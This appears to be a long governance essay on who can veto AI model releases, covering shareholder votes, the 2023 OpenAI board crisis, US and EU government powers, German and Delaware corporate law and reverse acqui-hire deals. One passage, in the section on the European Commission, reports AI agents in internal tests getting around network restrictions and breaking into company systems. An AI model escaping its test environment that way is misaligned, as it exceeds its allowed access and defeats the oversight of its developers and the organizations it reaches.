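|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

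If some holders of ten-vote shares supported a proposal or did not vote, outside support was lower than the figure in the last column. The founders' votes clearly decided the proposal on voting rights, but all of the AI proposals would have failed even without those votes.

Requiring a higher majority would give shareholders other than Page and Brin more power. If releasing a model needed three quarters of the votes, as a Holzmüller approval needs three quarters of the capital present, Page and Brin could not approve it alone. At the turnout of June 2026, the other shareholders could block a release with about 63% of their votes. Assuming both founders voted against it, the most popular AI proposal got about 31% of the other shareholders' votes, roughly half the share needed to block a release.

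Meta's founder has even firmer control, with 60.8% of the votes. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* reports that Meta's shareholders rejected all ten shareholder proposals in 2026. The one on AI training data got 10.2% of the votes.

At Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, more than 26% of the votes in 2025 supported a report on how well the company checks whether customers, including armed forces, use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. The figure comes from Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement in support of the proposal, which returns to the ballot on December 8, 2026. The vote suggests that a sizeable minority of owners cares about harm to outsiders. Under a three-quarters rule, a minority of that size could block a release. But investors give up little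 by voting for a report, and some of the 26% might not vote against a profitable model.

Glass Lewis, which advises funds on how to vote, concludes that investors are reluctant to override a board on AI unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. This supports the critics, who expect shareholders to approve nearly every release. Defenders can answer that British shareholders never rejected a deal either, but the vote still seems to have made managers more careful. However, a vote has that effect only if managers believe they could lose it, and they cannot lose a simple majority vote at a company whose founders hold a majority and support the release.

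Shareholder proposals are also a fragile way to get a question onto the ballot. In the 2026 season, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, largely stopped reviewing companies' reasons for excluding them. Submissions fell from 951 to about 789, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals that year, and none came to a vote. The year before, four of the twelve it tried to exclude came to a vote. Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). A veto written into the certificate of incorporation would not depend on the company's goodwill.

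### OpenAI's board against its investors and staff

In November 2023 OpenAI's investors had no vote. A nonprofit board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission. OpenAI had advised investors in writing to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On Friday, November 17, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The other two directors were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chairman and resigned the same day. The board gave little explanation beyond saying that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

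Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would come back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

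The investors had no vote but got the result they would probably have voted for. They succeeded because the staff could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A mission body can therefore hold all the formal power and still depend on people who want the company to be worth more.

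According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors may have read their legal duty correctly, but most of the staff would have moved to Microsoft and built similar models there, under a board that answers to shareholders. Letting the company collapse might therefore have ended the nonprofit board's influence over the technology without stopping its development.

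Critics of mission bodies object that four people elected by neither shareholders nor the public nearly broke up a company whose chatbot had about 100 million weekly users, and never fully explained why. Shareholders who wanted to dismiss a chief executive would normally have to make their case to other shareholders first.

In the crisis, the directors dismissed a popular leader because they no longer trusted him, not because of a dispute over one dangerous model. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can now order a release to be postponed, and employees would have less reason to resign over one such delay. The crisis is also relevant to Anthropic, where employees who own shares may have a say in whether the founders can overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees faced a comparable choice and supported the chief executive.

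### What governments can stop

A government answers, at least indirectly, to the people whom a release might harm. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes two quite different roles that the United States took on in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which officials would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Under the framework alone, officials can test a model and ask for changes but cannot forbid its release.

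On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners, and here they gave the government real power to stop a model. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 merely because the government asked. Companies have good reason to grant such requests when the government can also order a withdrawal, and Lawfare's analysis treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

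Voters cannot easily judge how officials use this power. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November. The government also buys AI systems itself and competes with China, so it may judge acceptable risk differently from a hospital. Export controls are poorly suited to domestic safety because they might not cover a release limited to American users and cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

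The European Commission can also stop a model, but developers do not need its approval beforehand. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Under article 93 of the *AI Act*, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only in the European market. A developer with a turnover of €60 billion that refused would risk a fine of up to €1.8 billion.

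The Commission's powers before a release are less clear. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount the incident and add that Anthropic found four cases of its own models getting into real organizations' systems during tests. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Some lawyers argue that the *AI Act*'s research exemption covers such tests.

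### A named decision owner and a supervisor who can say stop

*Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, proposes an approver that is independent of the company and could begin work without a new law. A month earlier, Dario Amodei had promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same terms as employees, and Sam Altman had made the same commitment for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but object that such evaluators can only ask questions, warn and publish.

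They first want a named person to own every consequential decision. Before releasing a model, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. It would publish a summary naming the decision's owner but keep the challengers' names confidential, so that junior staff could object without fear. If the release went badly, reviewers would ask whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, much as courts do under the business judgment rule.

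A decision owner could stop a release, but only as part of the company's own management. Higher approval would come from the proposal's other main element, a supervisor. This would be an independent team working inside the developer, with an employee's access and money from a fund to which all participating developers contribute. One person on the team would hold the power to stop three things:

- a training run above a stated amount of computing
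- the release of a model above a stated level of capability
- the operation of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment

That person would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. All three powers are fixed triggers that would cover the publication of a dangerous model's weights but not the sale of a developer's core capability, so shareholders would still need their own protection in a sale.

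The model for this is bank supervision. Bank supervisors can freeze a product or block a dividend, and a bank that dislikes their decision cannot stop paying them. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised one another by agreement. Their clearing house examined members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. Statute took over the task later. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a contract could start AI supervision in the same way. They also cite Credit Suisse as a warning. The Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years and had broad powers, but it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

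The supervisor cannot stop anything yet, because no developer has signed such a contract. As a first step, the proposal asks developers only to publish who holds each power and whether anyone has ever used or tested it, along with how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If checking keeps falling further behind, a developer may start on the next model before anyone understands the problems of the last one. In OpenAI's case, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

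Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if developers adopted the idea. The group's main evidence is a collection of fifty older mechanisms, from referees to quarantine, which they call "principles, not proof". The collection shows that societies often give somebody the power to say no, but not how often that power prevents harm.

They acknowledge that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A developer told to stop a release worth years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. A developer that signed alone might also fall behind its competitors, so the authors suggest that the stops take effect only after a set number of companies have signed. That would still not bind developers who refuse to sign, including any that publish their weights. Once the weights are public, as those of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1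 Pro are, there is no longer a single company in which to place a supervisor.

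## What an unclear test costs in predictability

The board has to work out when to ask for consent, no matter who holds a veto. An unclear test makes that hard, so companies spend money on legal advice, unnecessary votes and lawsuits. Germany's experience between the Holzmüller ruling of 1982 and the Gelatine rulings of 2004 gives a rough idea of the expense.

### Thresholds from 10% to nearly everything

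German scholars agreed that a transfer needed shareholder approval only if it was significant for the company, but not on how to measure that. Löbbe collected the proposals they made before 2004:

| What to measure | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| Assets on the balance sheet, or the value of the whole group | 10% |
| The company's assets | 15% to 50%, depending on the writer |
| Revenue, or the value of the whole business | 25% |
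| Nominal share capital | 50% |
| Assets, if the business also belongs to the company's core | 50% |
| The company's character or the structure of its main businesses | Any change, with no percentage |
| Closeness to a transfer of all assets | Blatant cases only, with no percentage |

Suppose a division held 20% of a company's assets and brought in 30% of its revenue. A board that moved it into a subsidiary would have needed a shareholder vote under the proposed thresholds of 10%, 15% and 25%, but not under those of 50%. The company's lawyers could not tell which threshold a court would choose, because the Federal Court of Justice had ruled only on a business with about 80% of the assets.

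As early as 1984, a commentator named Heinsius accused the court of creating a "desert of legal uncertainty". In 2000 Rosengarten asked, in the title of an essay published in English, whether the doctrine was "Still Crazy after All These Years". Some of this criticism reflected hostility to the doctrine itself. Heinsius also objected that the judges had overridden the statute, and a clearer ruling would not have resolved that objection.

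### Votes held just in case

Boards' behavior is better evidence of the unclear test's effects than commentators' opinions. According to Löbbe, companies routinely asked the general meeting whenever they had the slightest doubt about whether they had to, so that nobody could sue them later for not asking. No count of these votes is known.

Asking for approval as a precaution could backfire, as it did for the gelatine company. In the partnership case, its management board asked for an approval that the Federal Court of Justice later found unnecessary. The request gave the board's opponents a resolution to attack, and they fought it all the way to that court. In the sister case, the shareholders voted in 2000 and the litigation ended in April 2004.

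Löbbe adds that such votes attracted "professional shareholders", people who bought a few shares to challenge resolutions. Baums, Keinath and Gajek (2007), in *Fortschritte bei Klagen gegen Hauptversammlungsbeschlüsse*, explain that many resolutions, such as those on capital increases, take effect only after a court enters them in the commercial register. The judge in charge of the register could wait until a pending lawsuit was over, so even a hopeless suit could stop a deal. It worked like an injunction that carried no cost or risk for the plaintiff. If a delay cost the company €1 million a month and the first court took seven months, the company would gain by settling for anything below €7 million, even if it was certain to win.

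### 453 lawsuits, few of them about Holzmüller

In an earlier study, *Rechtstatsachen zur Beschlusskontrolle im Aktienrecht*, Theodor Baums, Vogel and Tacheva counted lawsuits against shareholder resolutions, using companies' announcements of the suits in Germany's official gazette. They found 453 between 1980 and 1999, with 19 in the first five years and 191 in the last five. Shareholders were also passing more resolutions, but that explains only part of the rise, because the number of suits per 1,000 resolutions grew from about 0.9 in the early 1980s to about 4.8 in the late 1990s.

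A few people sued repeatedly. One plaintiff appeared in 38 of the announcements and another in 35. Private investors with tiny holdings brought 106 of the 126 cases in which the researchers could identify the plaintiffs.

Holzmüller accounts for at most a small share of these challenges. The researchers looked closely at 207 cases, in which plaintiffs had attacked 286 resolutions. Eight of those, or 3%, were votes on management questions that the board had put to the shareholders, which is the form a Holzmüller approval took at the time. Another 33 were about restructurings, and the doctrine may have played a part in some of them. Even if it played a part in all of them, the total would be 41 resolutions, or 14%. Plaintiffs more often attacked votes endorsing the conduct of the management board or the supervisory board (69) and votes on capital measures (52).

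The timing also counts against Holzmüller as the main cause of the suits. Gelatine made the test much clearer in 2004, yet around 2009 shareholders were still filing well over 200 suits a year. That figure may count several suits against one resolution separately. Plaintiffs' power to block entries in the register is a better explanation, and parliament targeted it in 2005. Courts can now clear certain contested resolutions for registration, ideally within three months, and listed companies must disclose what they pay to settle. A Holzmüller approval on its own normally needs no entry in the register, so plaintiffs had less power over it.

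The unclear test exposed companies to an avoidable risk, because every precautionary shareholder vote gave plaintiffs a chance to find missing information or a mistake in how the meeting was called or run. Of the 622 breaches of statute that plaintiffs alleged, 369 were of these kinds. A board that acts alone holds no shareholder meeting and so avoids them. Plaintiffs often found a real mistake. Of the 231 cases that ended in a contested judgment, they won 69 outright and another 31 in part.

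### What Gelatine cured

The Federal Court of Justice ended the argument over the low thresholds by requiring a vote only when the business is about as important as the harbour in Holzmüller. A division with 20% of the assets and 30% of the revenue is now clearly exempt. Löbbe expected boards to stop calling precautionary votes on measures far below 80%, though he thought a board might still call one in special cases to protect its members from claims.

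The court did not say which measure counts or whether the doctrine covers sales and purchases. Schulz and Pikulska still described legal uncertainty in practice 21 years later. But the uncertainty now affects far fewer companies, because a board has to worry only about moving most of the business, not a tenth of it as in 1990.

### Three Delaware cases and one vague phrase

Delaware has lived with an open test for even longer. Section 271 requires a stockholder vote on a sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets, and the courts have never turned the phrase into a percentage. Strine (2004), in *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc*, his ruling on the sale of London's *Daily Telegraph*, compares that sale with two earlier ones:

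| Case | What the business for sale represented | Vote needed? |
|---|---|---|
| *Gimbel* (1974) | 26% of total assets, 41% of net assets | No |
| *Katz* (1981) | 51% of assets, 44.9% of sales, 52.4% of pre-tax operating income | Yes |
| *Hollinger* (2004) | 56% to 57% of asset value, 49% of revenue | No |

*Gimbel* and *Katz* are consistent with a threshold of around half, but *Hollinger* is not, because the newspaper group made up a larger share of the seller's assets and revenue than the business in *Katz* did.

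The judges focused on different facts. The company in *Katz* made steel drums and wanted to sell the business that had made its profits and start producing plastic drums. The court saw this as a radical break with its past. Strine looked at what Hollinger International would have left. It would keep a group of Chicago newspapers that had earned more than the *Telegraph* group in each of the two previous years, so it could remain a profitable publisher. It had also bought and sold newspapers throughout its existence. In 2000 it sold most of its Canadian papers, part of a group that brought in about half of its revenue, and nobody demanded a vote.

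The choice of measure mattered as much as the choice of question. In 2003 the *Telegraph* group made up 35.7% of Hollinger International's assets at book value, but 56% to 57% of their value based on bids from possible buyers. It contributed 57.4% of the company's operating earnings before depreciation, but only 41.9% if the loss-making units are left out and just the London and Chicago groups are counted. A lawyer could honestly have told the board that the sale involved either about a third of the company or well over half.

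Strine called the result in *Katz* a striking departure from the words of the statute and admitted that the case law offered "less than ideal certainty". His own ruling should have made the law more predictable, since it tied "substantially all" to "essentially everything". But he sat on the same court that had decided *Katz*, so he could not definitively overrule it. *Del. Chancery Addresses “Substantially All” Issue in Asset Deal Challenge* (2023), a post on DealLawyers.com, still described the courts' efforts to explain the phrase as "a mixed bag at best".

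Delaware's vague test nevertheless seems to cause companies less trouble than Germany's did, because Delaware's courts can tell them within weeks what it means. Strine ruled on July 29, 2004, six days after the parties had submitted the case. The German proceedings that Baums and colleagues examined took seven months in the first court and 36 months on average if they went through all three.

### When to fix the content in advance

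*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of law by when their content is decided. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, the lawmaker decides the content before people act. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed, a judge decides it afterwards. Fixed triggers are rules in this sense, and open tests are standards.

Writing a rule takes more work than writing a standard, because somebody has to study the problem in advance. But everyone who wants to obey a standard has to predict what a judge will decide, and the judge then has to study the problem anyway. A rule therefore takes less work overall when the same situation comes up often.

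Invented figures can show when a list of AI decisions that need approval is worth writing instead of a general clause. Suppose a good list costs €3 million more to write. Checking a planned decision against it costs €10,000, whereas a legal opinion on the general clause costs €160,000. The list saves €150,000 each time, so it pays for itself after 20 decisions. If ten developers each release a new version every month, they reach that number in two months. A single developer that sells its core capability once every ten years would take 200 years, so a general clause would serve it better.

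AI complicates this because a list goes out of date. A list that experts have to rewrite every year at the same cost is worthwhile only if it settles at least 20 decisions a year. A list in an industry-wide statute would easily settle that many release decisions, but one in a small company's founding documents might not.

Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to follow the law if they can look up its content before they act. A judge reviewing a release may know exactly how dangerous the model was, but the board had to act before the ruling existed. If directors can't predict the ruling, the judge's better information doesn't improve the board's decision.

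He also separates when the law gets its content from how detailed it is. A list with separate limits for hacking, biology and publication of the weights can distinguish cases as finely as a judge, although it takes more work to write. Critics of lists often complain that a number covers harmless cases and misses dangerous ones, but that is a fault of simple rules.

### When a board will ask

The German habit of asking whenever in doubt follows from simple arithmetic. All the figures in this example are invented. A board wants to move a division into a subsidiary, and holding a vote first would cost the company €5 million in delay. If the board doesn't ask and a court later finds that it should have, the company loses €200 million, because it has to undo the transfer and compensate investors. Let *p* be the chance that the law requires a vote. The board saves money by asking if

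*p* × €200 million > €5 million,

which is true whenever *p* is greater than 2.5%. A lawyer who is 97% sure that no vote is necessary would still have to recommend one.

Across the economy, if 100 companies each face a 4% chance of needing a shareholder vote and all of them ask for one, they spend €500 million on delay. Only €20 million of that goes on the four votes that were necessary. The companies spend the other €480 million because they can't tell in advance which four need a vote. Never asking would still cost more, since four companies would lose €200 million each. Some of the unnecessary votes may also do good, since British buyers seem to have paid less for their acquisitions when they needed a vote.

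Small changes in the assumptions change the 2.5% figure considerably. If one vote in ten provokes a lawsuit that costs €30 million, asking costs €8 million on average and the figure rises to 4%. If the board can add the question to the agenda of an upcoming annual meeting, asking may cost only €200,000, which lowers the figure to 0.1%. Managers have a further reason to ask, because they gain protection from claims while the company bears the cost of the delay.

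The cost of delaying an AI release depends on what the developer wants to do. Elbmodell, an invented developer, earns about €70 million a month from its most capable model. If a successor would raise that by half, delaying it by a month would cost €35 million. Publishing the weights brings in no money directly, so a month's delay might cost only €5 million.

| Invented case | Cost of asking | Cost of wrongly not asking | The board asks if the chance that it must exceeds |
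|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted release | €35 million | €100 million | 35% |
| Publication of the weights, counting only the company's losses | €5 million | €200 million | 2.5% |
| Publication, counting expected damage to outsiders as well | €5 million | €1.2 billion | 0.4% |
| Publication, if a court would award almost nothing | €5 million | €2 million | It never asks |

Under an unclear test, Elbmodell would therefore release most hosted models without asking for consent, even when there was a serious chance that it needed it. If a committee could answer in two days, the delay would cost about €2.3 million, and the board would ask whenever the chance that it needed consent was above 2.3%.

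The last two rows matter most. Elbmodell's board has no financial reason to count the €1 billion of expected damage to hospitals and other outsiders, so it asks for approval less readily than the public would want. The board may not expect to lose €200 million either, because nobody can reverse a publication and shareholders whose shares have gone up will struggle to prove a loss. If the worst it expects is €2 million in legal costs, it won't ask even when it is certain that it should. Clearer wording would not help in that case, because the board would ignore a precise rule for the same reason.

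### What vagueness is good for

Delaware's legislature chose a vague phrase on purpose. Before 1967 the statute's text covered only a sale of "all" the assets. Lawyers assumed courts would also apply it to a sale of nearly everything, and the legislature added "substantially" to make sure a company could not avoid a vote by keeping some property it didn't need.

Companies can avoid a precise threshold by staying just below it, as American buyers did when they paid partly in cash to stay under the 20% limit on new shares. "Substantially all" sets no such threshold, and the seller in *Hollinger* tried to avoid a vote another way, by arguing that it was selling nothing because the *Telegraph* belonged to a subsidiary six levels down. Strine pointed out that accepting this argument would have made the vote easy to sidestep, since most public companies hold their businesses through subsidiaries,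 though he acknowledged that such a clear rule would guide companies and keep them out of court. He left the point undecided, and the legislature closed the gap the following year.

However, vagueness deters careful boards more than reckless ones. After *Hollinger*, a board determined to avoid a vote would find a law firm willing to write that a sale of 55% is not "substantially all". No legal opinion would help that board if the rule instead listed sales of "more than 50% of revenue". The best protection against evasion may be a general clause combined with a list of specific cases, as in the Dutch article.

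Defenders of open tests also expect precedent to make the tests clearer over time. Kaplow's analysis supports this up to a point, because once a court has ruled, the next board in the same position has something close to a rule. In Delaware, a board that sells a quarter of its assets has been able to rely on *Gimbel* since 1974. But precedent can also make a test less clear, as *Katz* did seven years later, and it took another 23 years for Strine to push back.

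In Germany, the lower courts did not settle the matter. Löbbe cites ten of their rulings from the 1990s, on sales, mergers and transfers to subsidiaries, and concludes that they contributed little. The highest court settled it only with its two Gelatine judgments, 22 years after Holzmüller. Precautionary votes may have lengthened the wait, because when every company in doubt asks its shareholders and gets a comfortable majority, nobody has much reason to go to court.

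### Would AI produce enough cases in time?

An open test for AI models would start with no precedents and would probably accumulate them slowly. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they seldom sell their core capability. They release models often, but a court would rule on a release only if someone were entitled to sue and willing to pay for the lawsuit. The public benefit corporation, for example, had existed for 13 years before a Delaware court ruled on what its directors owe in a sale of control.

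The cases that did arise would move slowly in Germany. If Elbmodell published its weights in December 2026 and a shareholder sued at once, the highest court would finish with a case of average length at the end of 2029. If that court sent the case back for more fact-finding, it could last until 2033, since such cases took 79 months on average in the 1980s and 1990s. In the Cologne dispute, the final appeal is still pending six years after the board's decision.

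Delaware's courts could rule within weeks, but a hurried judge decides as little as possible. Strine declined to decide whether section 271 covered sales by subsidiaries because he had so little time. In a dispute over a model, a judge under the same time pressure would have to assess contested safety tests, which few judges have seen, instead of sales figures and bids.

A ruling's usefulness also depends on how long it stays relevant. The 26% in *Gimbel* means the same today as it did in 1974. A ruling that a model was dangerous because it broke into a simulated hospital network in 40% of its attempts would soon become outdated as the tests, the hospitals' defences and the competing models changed. By the time the next board wanted to rely on it, anyone might be able to download a similar model for free.

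Rulings on general points would last longer. A court could decide, for example, that a developer arguing that its release adds no danger may point to a competitor's published weights but not to a competitor's hosted service. A board could still use that ruling ten years later, whatever models could do by then. Just a handful of such rulings would make an open test much easier to apply, but the first developers to face the test would have to act without them.

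## Whether a veto would work in time and resist avoidance

A board that knows it needs consent may still go ahead without it. How much an objector can then achieve depends on how soon they reach a court and whether the court can still undo the decision.

### What a shareholder can get from a court

The most useful remedy comes before the decision takes effect. Schulz and Pikulska explain that a shareholder who learns of a plan in time can sue for an injunction, a court order that forbids the board to carry it out. German courts can issue a temporary order within days in urgent cases. But under section 945 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, applicants must compensate the other side if the order later proves unjustified, even if they acted in good faith. Elbmodell, the invented developer, would lose about €35 million if an order delayed its new hosted model by a month. A shareholder with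 €50,000 of shares would have to be very sure of the law to risk owing that much.

Once the management board has carried out the plan, the shareholder can usually get only a declaration that it acted unlawfully. A declaration changes nothing by itself, but it helps prepare a claim for damages against the managers. That claim belongs to the company, and the supervisory board is supposed to pursue it. If it does not, shareholders with at least 1% of the capital, or shares with a nominal value of €100,000, can ask a court to let them pursue it.

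The company must also prove a loss, which is hard if publication raised its share price. If hospitals later won €1 billion from Elbmodell over attacks carried out with the model, it would have a loss to claim, but no manager could pay that much.

Courts seldom reverse a completed measure. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2005 that a capital increase cannot be reversed once it is in the commercial register. On another view, a court could undo a faulty increase, but only for the future, so the new investors would keep any dividends already received. For a time, it was also unclear whom a plaintiff should sue. Löbbe reports that the 1982 judges wanted claims for the return of assets to be brought against the company, whereas some writers favored suing the management board. A plaintiff who chose wrongly might not have had time to start again.

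Delaware's courts face the same practical limit. In December 2025 the state's Supreme Court restored Elon Musk's 2018 Tesla pay package, which a lower court had cancelled. A court can cancel a deal in this way only if it can put everyone back where they started, and Musk had already done six years of work. A judge asked to cancel a licence-and-hire deal would have a similar problem, because the researchers would already have shared what they knew with the buyer.

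### Why a month is too long

German courts expect a shareholder to sue within about a month, and Löbbe reports that most lawyers accept this yardstick. The largest shareholder in the Cologne case lost her right to sue after about five months. A month is reasonable for a transfer to a subsidiary, which the company can reverse, but it is useless for published weights because a shareholder would have to sue before publication to stop the release.

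If German law had applied to Moonshot, an objecting shareholder would have had the twelve days between the hosted release and publication to find a lawyer and obtain an order. The order would then have had to stay in force through the notice period for a general meeting. If Moonshot had not announced the publication date in advance, no order could have come in time.

Under the rule of internal effect, a missing approval normally leaves deals with outsiders valid. This rule matters less for publication than one might expect, because even if the law made an unapproved publication void, people who had downloaded the weights would still have the files. They would lose their permission to use them, which might lead law-abiding companies to delete the files but would not stop criminals from keeping them.

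Internal effect matters more when the developer gives the weights to a single customer. A customer who did not know that consent was missing can normally keep using the model. The developer can prevent this by making the contract take effect only once the approver has signed, because the customer could not then claim not to have known about the requirement.

A court has more time to act if the model is hosted, because it can order the developer to switch the model off. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 when the American government forced it to. A ruling three weeks late still prevents whatever harm the model would have caused afterwards.

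A company's rules can provide the time that courts cannot. They could require ten working days' written notice to the approver before any publication or handover of weights, and treat silence as a refusal. For a hosted release, where delay does more harm and a mistake is easier to correct, silence could count as consent. The company could also promise to pay the approver's legal costs, including any damages for an unjustified injunction, because a small foundation acting as approver might otherwise not dare to seek an injunction.

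A technical lock would work faster than any lawsuit. The company could encrypt the export copy of the weights and give the approver half of the key, so that neither could unlock it alone. An insider could still take the weights from the servers that run the model, because those need a usable copy. But the insider would have to breach the company's security as well as break its rules, and few boards would order someone to do that.

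### Four deals that were not acquisitions

A buyer can also obtain a developer's core capability without doing anything that company law clearly treats as a sale. *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era*, a newsletter article, counts at least six large deals between March 2024 and July 2025 in which the buyer hired the founders, licensed the technology and left the company "technically alive".

Microsoft made the first of these in March 2024 with Inflection, which developed the chatbot Pi. It paid about $650 million for technology and talent, according to Tech Monitor. Microsoft received a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and hired most of its 70 employees. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and turned to business customers. It used the licence fee to pay some investors 1.5 times what they had invested, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference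 technology licensing agreement* (2025). Inflection was a public benefit corporation, but that form gives nobody outside the board a veto.

In August 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal with the chatbot company Character.AI. *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) reported that Google received a non-exclusive licence to the company's language models. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with part of the research team. Most of the staff stayed to run the app, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. Investors sold their shares at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to a person familiar with the deal in a report carried by The Edge Malaysia (2024).

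Google used the same structure in July 2025 for Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool. It paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of the researchers. The product and most of the staff stayed at Windsurf. Google's deal became public on a Friday, and by Monday another AI company, Cognition, had agreed to buy what was left. A shareholder who wanted to challenge Google's deal in court would have had only the weekend to act before the second deal was agreed.

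In the largest of the four deals, in December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that around 90% of the employees would join Nvidia, including the chief executive and the president. Most shareholders were to receive about 85% of their money at once and the rest during 2026. Groq kept its cloud service and continued under its former finance chief. Its earlier valuation was close to $7 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025).

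Competition law gives buyers a reason, unrelated to shareholders, to prefer this structure. They generally do not have to notify the American competition authorities because they acquire neither voting shares nor assets, according to panellists at a discussion summarized by Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm. The analyst Stacy Rasgon wrote that a non-exclusive licence in the Groq deal "may keep the fiction of competition alive".

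### Did the shareholders have to agree?

No stockholder vote on any of the four licences is known. But the sellers were private companies, and Delaware lets stockholders consent in writing without a meeting, so some stockholders may have approved a licence privately.

It is doubtful whether Delaware's rule on sales of substantially all assets required shareholders' consent. A seller that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns its technology and may license it to others, and employees are not assets that a company can sell.

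Investors in start-ups usually negotiate further consent rights. Many American start-ups adapt a model charter from the National Venture Capital Association, an industry group. The charter treats an "exclusive license" of substantially all assets like a sale of the company, which normally needs the investors' consent. It does not treat a non-exclusive licence this way. A buyer loses little by accepting a non-exclusive licence if it has also hired the only people who could develop the technology for anyone else.

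The shareholders would probably have approved the deals anyway. Groq's deal valued the company at almost three times its earlier valuation, and Inflection's investors made a profit. The law firm Ashurst notes that buyers often take a licence to protect themselves against claims by the company or its shareholders over intellectual property that the founders bring with them. Paying shareholders well also reduces the risk of such claims, since shareholders who have made a profit rarely sue.

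A veto over the licence would also have been weaker than it looks. California does not let employers enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor, so if Inflection's investors had refused the licence, most of the team could still have gone to Microsoft. The investors would have been left with a nearly empty company and without the $650 million. Without the licence, Microsoft could not lawfully have used Inflection's models or trade secrets, so refusing would have strengthened the investors' bargaining position, but it would hardly have kept the company intact.

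### Character.AI from Google's deal to a bankruptcy auction

Character.AI is an example of what can happen to a company when its founders leave. Its employees then took over ownership, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Executives later discussed raising money at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using its chatbots, and it settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026.

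The company then lost its leaders a second time. In September 2026 Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, who took many of his technical staff with him (Siegler, 2026, *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*). On October 12 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, which its new chief executive attributed to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, 2026, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property.

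According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wanted to "sell, license or dispose of" all or substantially all of its assets. Outside bankruptcy, a sale on that scale would normally have required a stockholder vote, but in a bankruptcy sale under federal law, a judge's approval replaces that vote. The judge approved the bidding rules on November 4, and objections to the sale itself were due by November 18, so a trust or foundation that wanted to oppose the sale would have had two weeks to study it and file an objection.

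The auction was set for December 1, fifty days after the bankruptcy filing. The winner was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on November 13. It is due to receive the brand, the apps and the AI models for more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won its licence for the $20 million it had offered. Together, the two bids equal about 2% of the company's valuation in Google's deal, although lawsuits and two rounds of departures had left the company with less to sell.

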